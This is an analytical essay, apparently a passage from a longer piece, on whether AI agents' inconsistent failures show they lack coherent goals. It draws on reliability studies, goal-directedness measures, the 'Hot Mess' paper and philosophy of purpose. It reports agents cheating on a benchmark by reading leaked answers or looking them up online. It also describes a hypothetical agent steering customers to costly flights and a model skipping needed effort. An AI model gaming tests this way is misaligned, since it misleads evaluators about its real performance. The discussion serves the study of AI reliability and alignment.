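However, the best agents resemble agent A much more than agent B. The most accurate agent in the tracker succeeded 80.0% of the time, the same as A and B, and its outcome consistency was 0.85. With five runs per task, a task with mixed results loses either 0.64 or 0.96 of a point, so a score of 0.85 implies mixed results on 16% to 23% of tasks. On the rest, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. For the least consistent agent, which scored 0.55, the same calculation gives 47% to 70%. Agents do fail at things they have done correctly before, as premise 1 states, but the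 best agents in the study did so on a minority of tasks.

In the robustness tests, most agents coped with failing tools and changed formats, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers only reworded the request. Most leading models lost little accuracy from rewording on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA, apparently because a slightly different reading of the question led the agent to run a different web search.

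Of the study's findings, sensitivity to wording bears most directly on goals, because an agent that pursues a goal coherently should keep doing so when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. But one of the study's sample paraphrases blurred the meaning by changing a customer's three checked bags to "a few bags with me", three in total, which could just as well describe hand luggage. An agent that books the wrong baggage after such a change has hardly lost track of its goal. That sample comes from a different style of rewording than the one used for the main results, though GPT-4o produced both.

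Agents improved more at estimating how often they succeed overall than at telling which tasks they had failed. On the mock airline tasks, most agents' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The most accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.54 on discrimination, the measure of this ability, where 0.5 is chance. A company can't rely on such an agent to ask for help at the right moments, even if it is instructed to ask when unsure.

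The Brier score depends partly on accuracy, although the researchers claim that their measures are independent of it. An agent that succeeds on half its tasks and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75. One that succeeds on 95% and always states 95% confidence scores about 0.95, though it is equally well calibrated and no better at telling its failures from its successes. Some of the small rise in overall reliability may therefore reflect the rise in accuracy.

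The newest models broke fewer rules. Serious violations were rare and were most often wrong charges and refunds. Harm scores vary widely between agents, but they cover only the tasks in which an agent broke a rule, so the scores for the most compliant agents are based on only a few cases.

One smaller finding counts against the view that agents have weak goals. On GAIA's harder questions, the Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions, which Rabanser and colleagues describe as a "try harder" strategy. This looks like ChatGPT Agent's persistence with its drop-down menu, but the extra actions could also be aimless wandering, and the number of actions isn't enough to tell which.

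### Newer models

At the end of November 2026, Princeton University's tracker still listed the same 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in April and May. Their developers have since released stronger models, and the evidence on those models comes from other tests.

The closest equivalent is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published on 24 November. It tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts in families of four, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly and got every family right at least once in four tries. When a family counted only if the model got it right every time, their average fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test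 scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time therefore persists in current models, on questions that a child could answer. But the test covers models answering questions, not agents carrying out tasks, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. The test also does not separate inconsistency from brittleness, because the prompts within a family differ slightly and a model that always gets one of them wrong fails the whole family.

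*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents that use recent models on multi-stage data analysis, with three attempts at each task. On one group of tasks, labelled "stop", an agent using GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts at every task it solved at least once. On another group, labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts, and the failures recurred on each attempt. These repeated failures are the same kind of unreliability as agent A's, and a company could plan around them.

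### Why the researchers might be wrong

In their post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list three ways their view could be wrong. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and they invite others to propose different ones. Accuracy might become so high that reliability stops mattering. Reliability might also be improving quickly enough in absolute terms, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy.

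They think unpredictable failures would cease to be a problem for an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks only if its accuracy reached three to five "nines", meaning 99.9% to 99.999%. An airline agent that handled 1,000 requests a day would then make between one mistake a day and one every hundred days. They don't think agents built on language models are on course to reach that accuracy. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to the US government in March, they add that no current agent comes close.

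They concede that a straight line through their own data would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, much as Karpathy did with his march of nines. That expectation comes from engineering experience rather than the study, and they say "we just have to wait and see". The standard of three to five nines is also so demanding that human booking clerks surely don't meet it, and nobody concludes from this that the clerks have no goals.

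In an appendix to the study, Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that measuring reliability separately is redundant, because a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder tests. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability, as A and B do. This reasoning is correct, but the tracker's figures support the objection more than the reply suggests, since the six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate.

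The second objection is that people don't always want reliability, as Narayanan pointed out about creative writing. An agent that explores several routes may also get around an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise users to drop or reweight the measures that don't suit their purpose. For the argument about weak agency, this concession matters most for the measure of how consistently an agent orders its actions. Someone who takes a different route to work each day is no less set on getting there, so low scores on that measure are weak evidence of whether an agent has a goal.

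### Two benchmarks, one scaffold each

The study's coverage is narrow, as its authors acknowledge. It used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and another scaffold might have given quite different results. All 15 agents were commercial models running in research software, not commercial agents. The team plans to test products such as Claude Code and Codex but has not yet done so. Using GPT-4o to judge safety also adds errors.

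The scaffold caused some of the failures. While revising the study, the team found that agents had failed every GAIA task with an Excel file because a piece of software was missing. These failures were perfectly consistent but had nothing to do with the agents' abilities or goals. The team fixed the fault before publishing the final results. A company whose agent fails the same task every time should probably check the agent's tools first.

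The same audit found agents cheating. The test software had left the answers to GAIA questions in a folder that agents could open, and in many cases agents went straight to a website hosting a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answers. The team's earlier *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had also reported agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. The researchers closed these routes. Still, systems that can fail when a question is reworded could find another way to the right answer when one was available, which is the kind of flexibility the squirrel shows at the bird feeder.

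The tests were also short, with at most ten minutes for a GAIA question and five for an airline task. Detecting weak agency takes long runs with distractions, which the study did not include. The study lists the build-up of errors over long sessions as a subject for further research. It established that agents using models up to the spring of 2026 were inconsistent on at least a minority of short tasks, often sensitive to wording, and bad at recognising their own failures. Premise 1 holds to that extent, and it is compatible with brittle agency, with weak agency and with neither.

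Rabanser and colleagues did not study alignment, and they warn against treating a high reliability score as evidence of it. They write that an agent can be "consistent, robust, and calibrated while still pursuing goals misaligned with ..." For example, a flight agent could do very well on all three if it completed every change correctly but always steered the customer to the most expensive flight that met the request. The safety measures would detect this only if someone had written a rule against it.

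## Whether an unreliable system can still be pursuing a goal

According to premise 2, a system that pursued goals coherently would not fail in the ways commercial agents do. This is partly a claim about what it means to pursue a goal. Philosophers and psychologists worked on that question long before AI agents existed, and under the best-known answers, a system can pursue a goal without achieving it.

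### Romeo, iron filings and a torpedo

In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo moving towards Juliet to iron filings moving towards a magnet. Both move in a straight line when nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it and never go around its edge, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way. Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path as often as he needs to, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block it.

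James also described experiments on a headless frog. If an experimenter put acid on its right knee, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. After the experimenter amputated that foot, the frog would often use the left one instead. James left open whether this showed purpose in the spinal cord, but some physiologists thought it did, even though the frog didn't switch feet every time.

Ernest Nagel (1977) helped develop the modern version of this idea in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, credit him and an earlier writer, Sommerhoff, with its two marks, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is a system's tendency to return to its course after a disturbance. Plasticity is its ability to find a way to the same end from different starting points. Philosophers in this tradition count a system as goal-directed if it keeps approaching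 its goal or oscillating around it, even if it never arrives.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, extended the idea to machines. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition, and they thought all such behaviour needs negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal is used to correct the next movement. A clock is orderly but isn't heading for any final state. A gun can serve somebody's purpose but has none of its own. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own because signals from the target steer it. A good clock surely goes wrong much less often than a torpedo, so their account already separated purpose from reliability.

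Rosenblueth and colleagues' most useful example for premise 2 is a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that each correction overshoots and so requires a larger correction the other way. The failure comes from the attempt to reach the goal, since a patient who didn't want a drink would not have lifted the glass.

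Plasticity counts as evidence of a goal, but it lowers an agent's score for trajectory consistency. Rabanser and colleagues compare the order of actions in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of actions into the other. They divide that count by the length of the longer list and subtract the result from 1. Suppose the flight agent looks up the customer, opens the reservation, searches Thursday's flights and makes the change. On the next run it searches before opening the reservation. Two of the four actions must be replaced, so the pair scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, though the traveller gets the same flight both times. This example is weak evidence of a goal because nothing forced the agent to change the order. The evidence would be much stronger if the agent had changed its route because something blocked the first one.

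### The novice, the tiger and the tax return

A woman who learned chess last week loses almost every game. She leaves her queen where a pawn can take it, and tomorrow she may miss a threat that she noticed today. Her failures are frequent and inconsistent, like the agent failures described in premise 1. Yet she is trying to win, and her opponent can confirm this, because she will take the move back if he points at the pawn and offers to let her.

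Suppose a tiger fails in nine hunts out of ten. Its misses still show that it is trying to catch deer, because it turns when the deer turns and lands a yard away. The number of deer it kills wouldn't show this on its own, since falling branches also kill deer occasionally.

The third case is a man who wants to finish his tax return by Sunday. He has the papers and knows how to fill in the form, but he spends the weekend watching films. He has the goal in some sense, and he will be annoyed with himself on Monday. But the goal has little influence on what he does, which is what weak agency means.

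The novice and the tiger are counterexamples to premise 2, because both fail constantly while steadily pursuing one goal. Skill can also produce uneven results while the goal stays the same. A basketball player who makes 70% of her free throws aims at the same hoop every time. Her case answers a defender who might reply that real skill is steady, so an agent that handles a request on Monday and botches it on Tuesday must have lost its goal, not its skill.

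The example of the man with the tax return suggests a better premise, that a coherent goal pursuer uses any abilities it has that its goal requires. This premise is plausible, but a success rate can't test it, because the test requires knowing what the system could have done if it had made full use of its abilities.

### Predicting an erratic agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does, even if we haven't looked inside it. We can try to predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its design, or we can assume that it wants to win and will choose a move that helps. Dennett called the last approach the intentional stance.

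The stance works fairly well for an erratic flight agent. Someone who assumes that the agent is trying to find a Thursday flight will expect it to look for connecting flights if there is no direct one. Predicting that step from the billions of numbers in the model would be hopeless in practice, and knowing that the model continues text doesn't help much. The stance is less useful for predicting mistakes. Someone who assumed only that a model wanted the right answer would not have guessed that a remark about small kiwis could lead it to a wrong one. Knowing how developers trained the model helps more with mistakes like that. Dennett similarly thought that when a system malfunctions, we have to go back to its design or its physics.

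*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In its simplest example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

The calculation starts with a guess about the goal, which is that getting the cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and missing it is worth −1. The researchers then predict how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of success, because otherwise only a perfect mouse would count as having a goal. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything beyond the goal. The probability of each move is proportional to e^(βu), where u is the move's expected value and β is how strongly value governs behaviour. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always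 taking the cheese. The best fit for the 80% mouse is β = ln 2, because e^β/(e^β + e^−β) is then 0.8.

The mouse's score is how much better this model predicts the mouse's moves than a coin flip does. The researchers measure a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 for the model and ln 0.5 = −0.69 for the coin, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always takes the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

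The score measures evidence, which adds up over repeated decisions, so the 80% mouse's score of only 28% of the maximum gives premise 2 less support than it seems to. Taking the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, for example, is 47 times as probable for a mouse that goes for the cheese 80% of the time as for one that moves at random.

The number of options also affects how strong the evidence is. Suppose an agent has to choose one of the mock airline's 300 flights and picks the right one 80% of the time. By the same formula, it scores 4.06 out of a possible 5.70, or 71%, because an agent choosing at random would almost never succeed. The booking agent and the mouse are equally reliable, but the agent's record is much better evidence of a goal.

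The measure also gives perfect failure the same score as perfect success. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too, because its behaviour is clearly not accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

A low score may only mean that the observer guessed the wrong goal. The boat that circled for points would look aimless to someone measuring whether it was trying to finish the race. A high score can also mislead, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation scores perfectly if its supposed goal is just to perform those actions. For that reason, the researchers say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would give little insight. Their experiments used a 4-by-10 grid of squares with a cliff, not language models.

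### Abilities left unused

Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, who worked on the mouse measure, also led a study that comes closer to the case of the tax return. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

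where R is how well the model does on a task, R₀ is how well random choices would do, and R* is how well the model would do if it made full use of its own abilities. A score of 1 means that the model held nothing back, even if it did the task badly. A score of 0 means that it did no better than chance.

R* is difficult to find. The researchers had models stack simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was off by about 10%. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and they recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. R* was the average height of the towers in this simulation.

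For example, with four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the best pair is 17 cm. Suppose a model would average 16.8 cm if it fully used its measuring skill, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67. The 0.2 cm between 16.8 and 17 comes from a lack of skill and doesn't lower the score.

The other three tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model only had to name an arrangement. In the second, it also had to build the towers while the software replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and inserted Wikipedia excerpts into 20% of the status updates. In the third, it had to measure the blocks as well. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They used three, four and five blocks and ran each setting 30 times. The newest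 models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all eight are now several generations old.

Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, added "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor pair of towers. This closely matches the example of the man with the tax return. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and the researchers couldn't be sure they fell short at all.

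A model could score high for goal-directedness despite imperfect performance, and a model with stronger skills could score lower. No model was perfect at planning and building two towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on that task because they built about as well as they could. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly when building was all they had to do, but did no better than the others on the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some reason to think the score reflects a lasting trait of each model.

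Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even when encouraged, the model performed well below what its abilities allowed. People also try harder when encouraged, but if a goal's influence depends on encouragement, the goal is not very stable across wordings of the prompt.

To check whether the longer conversation was lowering performance, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. The study excluded runs that a model didn't finish within about 100 steps, which may have made the smaller models look better than they were. It also left out reasoning models, which often invented the software's replies. And it measured only pursuit of the goal in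 the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly. If so, a model that took too few measurements could have been consistently pursuing those goals instead.

### Successors from 2026

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took a different approach to separating skill from goals. It had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model from 2025, move through grids to a goal square. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the agent was not brittle in at least that respect.

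The researchers then trained a separate program to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model took itself, the goal and the walls to be. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. In these cases the agent resembles the chess novice, who plays to win on a board she has misread. The figure probably overstates how often this happens, because with only four possible moves, and sometimes two equally good ones, some matches must be luck. The reconstruction also got only about 70% of squares right, and overall the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one.

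Some of its other errors look more like a pull towards something other than the goal. When Arghal and colleagues put a key on the grid that unlocked a door on the way to the goal, the agent fetched it and succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not always suppress this association when keys were useless.

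In November, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals inside Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model for writing code. They gave it lists of two to four steps to program, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found an encoding of the next step in a small set of the components that gather information from earlier text, and could usually read it before the model had written any of the code for that step. When they copied the encoding from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same step in C++ roughly nine times out of ten. This is plasticity in a fairly literal sense, because the model reached the same end through two quite different sequences of symbols.

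The encoding also lasted until the step was finished. The model apparently kept rereading the task in the prompt and comparing it with the code written so far to work out what remained, rather than carrying the encoding forward. When the researchers made a larger set of these components read a different task list, the model switched to the step on that list about 94% of the time.

Whether this counts as having a goal depends on whose account is used. Michael Bratman described an intention as a commitment that resists reconsideration. If such a commitment must be a single state that lasts from start to finish, the model lacks one. Jerry Fodor required a goal to be explicitly represented whenever it causes behaviour, and the model meets that condition. Fodor's standard seems fairer here, since people who check their shopping list several times in one trip are still said to want the groceries.

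The model did less well on James's own test. Sen Sharma and colleagues mention in a footnote that models of this size don't robustly keep to a goal when someone puts an obstacle in their way. This is better evidence than failed bookings that current systems have weak goals. However, the model was far smaller and older than those in the leading commercial agents, and it ran without a scaffold that would let it try again.

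### Goals that somebody else sets

An agent that changes a traveller's flight could be pursuing a goal even if, as a critic might object, the goal belongs to the traveller. Employees pursue goals that others assign them, and Rosenblueth and colleagues called a torpedo intrinsically purposeful because of how it steers, even though somebody else chose its target.

The comparison with employees is imperfect, though. The Western University essay contrasts the engineer's picture of an agent with the economist's, in which an employer has to get employees to serve the firm's goals while they pursue their own. An airline clerk changes the flight because she wants her salary, and she would stop if the airline stopped paying her. She pursues the assigned goal because it serves one of her own, and it is not obvious that a commercial agent has any such goal.

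It does have tendencies that no user assigned, such as being drawn to the useless key. Researchers can also study which goals a model picks when it has a choice. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) points out that most benchmarks only test whether models can complete predefined tasks. Its experiment, borrowed from cognitive science, let models choose their own goals, and they chose differently from people. Even Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, matched their choices poorly. However, choosing a goal when asked is still very different from wanting a salary.

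So the objection doesn't show that agents have no goals, but it is relevant to how long their goals last. The clerk still wants her salary after the traveller hangs up, but if the agent's only goal is to fulfil the request in the chat, that goal ends when the chat does.

### When a goal explains nothing

The sceptic's best answer is that separating skill from goals makes goals too easy to ascribe. If we can blame every failure on a lack of skill, no behaviour can count against a goal. We could even claim that the iron filings want to go around the card but lack the skill. Romeo's love explains his behaviour because it rules out alternatives, such as standing with his face against the wall all night. Below some level of stability, a supposed goal no longer rules anything out, and we may as well stop ascribing it.

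If the mouse goes towards the cheese 60% of the time instead of 80%, its score falls from 0.19 to 0.02. It would then take about 190 trials to get evidence as strong as the 80% mouse gave in 20. The mouse may well still prefer cheese, but knowing this would hardly help anyone predict its next move.

The sceptic is right that there is such a threshold, but good commercial agents are probably well above it on short tasks, as the example of the 300 flights suggests. The sceptic can object that doing better than random choice is weak evidence of a goal, since a habit could do that too. Psychologists distinguish habits from goals by changing what the outcome is worth. If a rat has eaten its fill and keeps pressing the lever for food, the pressing is a habit. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to change the task halfway through, and in the coding experiment the model changed its behaviour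 when the task changed.

The threshold applies separately to each goal we ascribe to an agent. Every step of a ten-minute run can be explained by the goal of moving a passenger to a Thursday flight, but that doesn't mean the agent is also trying to make the airline money, and a short test of booking flights could not show that it is. The arguments for catastrophe depend on agents having longer-lasting goals of this second kind. A sceptic can therefore accept that the agent was trying to change the flight and still ask for evidence that an agent keeps any goal for a month.

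## Whether agents' errors are random or aim at something

A system that steadily pursues the wrong goal should consistently err in the same direction, while the errors of a system with no steady goal should vary without a pattern. A sceptic can therefore look for goals by comparing an agent's failures with one another rather than counting them. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for several kinds of task, and its results are the most direct experimental evidence for the view that current AI systems are incoherent.

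### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher who later co-wrote the study, proposed the idea in a blog essay. He argued that the usual story of AI catastrophe assumes a "supercoherent" machine, one that pursues a goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. People seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, he wrote, and they are "total hot messes" who change their aims and sabotage themselves. His hot mess theory holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

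He tested the theory by surveying researchers he knew in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five raters then ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Within each category, the smarter entities tended to rank lower for coherence. AI models ranked as far less coherent than living things of similar intelligence.

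The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been ranking the same thing. A thermostat sits in the most coherent corner of one of Sohl-Dickstein's charts. A reader of his essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, objected that a thermostat looks like a coherent goal pursuer only in a narrow set of contexts, and that a candle under the sensor is enough to put it outside them. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that a crow might look less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of the crow's actions. He also pointed out that a smarter system could be less coherent and still get more done, if its abilities grew faster than its coherence shrank.

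### Bias, variance and agents A and B

Hägele and colleagues replaced the raters' opinions with a calculation from statistics. If an archer's arrows all land a foot to the left of the bullseye, her error is bias. If they land all around the bullseye, her error is variance. The average squared distance from the target is always the sum of two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of a system's error that comes from variation between attempts (variance divided by error). It is 0 if the system makes the same error every time, and 1 if its errors average out to the right answer.

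For a task that an agent can only pass or fail, we can count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the target is always 1. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p. A failure misses the target by 1 and a success doesn't miss it, so the average squared error is 1 − p. The average result is p, which falls short of the target by 1 − p, so bias² is (1 − p)². The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), and the two parts do add up to 1 − p. Error-incoherence is therefore

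p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

In other words, an agent's error-incoherence on a single task is its success rate.

Agents A and B both succeed 80% of the time, but A always fails the same requests, while B has a 20% chance of failing any given request. A's error-incoherence is 0 because its results on a given request never vary. B's error on each request is 0.2, made up of 0.04 bias² and 0.16 variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. For a set of tasks, researchers divide the total variance by the total error. The result is the chance that an agent would succeed if it retried a task it had just failed, which is 0 for A and 80% for B.

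High error-incoherence is therefore a strange sign of missing goals. The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.8, while a mouse that moves at random scores only 0.5. If the first mouse improves to 90%, its error-incoherence rises to 0.9. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, by contrast, gives the random mouse the lowest possible score.

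A score of 0 also doesn't show whether an agent's errors are random or aim at something. Suppose a flight agent is asked to move a traveller to Thursday. It books Wednesday on the first attempt, cancels the trip on the second, and adds a bag on the third. Every attempt fails, so on a pass-or-fail test the variance is 0 and the failures count as perfectly systematic. An agent that steered every traveller to the same overpriced flight would get the same score. Multiple-choice tests can help distinguish these cases because they record which wrong answer the model gave.

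### What Hägele and colleagues found

The team did the research in the summer of 2025 under an Anthropic fellowship programme. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models from China. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA for graduate-level science and MMLU for general knowledge. The tasks also included SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real software problems and automatic tests check its code, and questionnaires about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives.

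The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each, so the variance on these benchmarks includes some brittleness as well as chance. On SWE-bench, they applied the pass-or-fail calculation above to each automatic test.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and the number of actions they took. This held for every task and model, and the researchers call it their most robust finding. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in almost every sample.

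The effect of model size was less clear. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on hard ones it stayed level or rose with size. Bias and variance both fell as the Qwen3 models got larger, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget, a setting that allows more thinking, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question helped much more, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging four of B's attempts would reduce the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. The researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers, but they note that this is often impractical for agents, whose actions may be irreversible.

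"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. It gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. That would be a clear case of weak agency, but it is very different from the paper's multiple-choice data, because a model that answers B to a chemistry question in one sample and C in the next may have been trying to answer it both times.

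### Do larger models become more erratic?

The claim about size drew the quickest objections. RobertM posted *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The post pointed out that for Gemma 3, a family of Google models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the study's three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence. Those two were apparently the survey and an experiment with tiny, specially trained models, so the only results for ordinary language models were mixed. In their revised blog post, the researchers call the relationship "inconsistent".

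Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a deeper problem in the arithmetic. When a model's answer was a single letter, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the measure based on logarithms. This version's averaging puts nearly all the weight on the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias disappears and the whole error counts as variance, however rare the mistakes. Graham and colleagues made up sets of nine answers and scored them with Hägele and colleagues' code. Eight right answers and one wrong one scored 1.000, the maximum. One right answer and eight identical wrong ones scored 0.125. Three answers for each of three options, as guessing would produce, scored 0.940.

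The total over many questions has the same problem, since it is roughly the number of times a model departs from its usual answer divided by the number of times it is wrong. Suppose a small model answers two questions nine times each. It always gets the first wrong and gets the second right six times, so it departs from its usual answer three times, is wrong twelve times in all and scores 3/12 = 0.25. On the same questions, a larger model always gets the first right and gets the second right eight times, so it departs once, is wrong once and scores 1. The larger model is steadier and more accurate, yet its error-incoherence is four times as high.

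Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original study's data, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in two of three model families, while all four other measures were lower for the largest model in every family. The pattern was the same on GPQA. The criticism applies mainly to the open models, because Hägele and colleagues asked the leading commercial models for a probability for each option, but it does apply to the main evidence on model size.

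None of this refutes the study, since Hägele and colleagues wanted to know what a model's remaining errors are like, not how many there are. But it does mean that the size result doesn't support premise 2. Inferring missing goals from erratic behaviour requires the behaviour to be erratic, and larger models were less erratic by the ordinary measures.

### Models trained to walk downhill

In the experiment with tiny models, Hägele and colleagues tried to measure goal pursuit directly. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by taking short steps downhill. They trained networks built like language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate the program's steps. They then started each network from 4,096 points and let it take 2,048 steps on its own.

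As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers infer that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small networks missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they had a different goal, so the result is weak evidence about misaligned systems.

The objection is fair, but the experiment also undermines the inference from incoherent errors to a lack of goals. The networks always picked their most probable next symbol, so the variance came from their different starting points, not from chance. A larger network's final positions were more scattered around the lowest point than shifted to one side of it. Like the tiger's near misses, these positions show what the system was heading for. Approaching the same goal from many starting points is also a case of plasticity.

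Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that among all systems that change step by step, those that optimise a fixed goal are extremely rare, so developers should not expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM replied, with a passage written by Claude, that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison but said it supported the argument, because developers have to work hard to get any such property. However, developers are working hard to get something close to goal optimisation, because customers want agents that can finish long tasks.

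### Why longer attempts vary more

The finding about longer reasoning holds up better. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest. If error-incoherence only tracked accuracy, it should have fallen on those questions, but it rose. The researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one, so the models failed more like B and less like A when they reasoned longer.

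In the comments on RobertM's post, one reader called the finding trivially obvious, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes and that there is no reason for consistent misalignment to grow with them. But the study counts every mistake a model repeats as bias, even those due to ignorance. Bias did grow on the longer questions, though less steeply than variance, and nobody could have known that in advance.

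*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers with any model, because of how the questions work. This seems plausible for multiple-choice tests. In the coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues stopped each run after an hour or 250 messages and scored an unfinished run as if the agent had changed nothing, so some long runs may have failed simply because they reached one of these limits.

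Compounding errors, which Marcus blamed for agents' unreliability, could also produce the pattern even if the agent's goal stays the same, because each added step is another chance to fail. Hägele and colleagues similarly write that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it.

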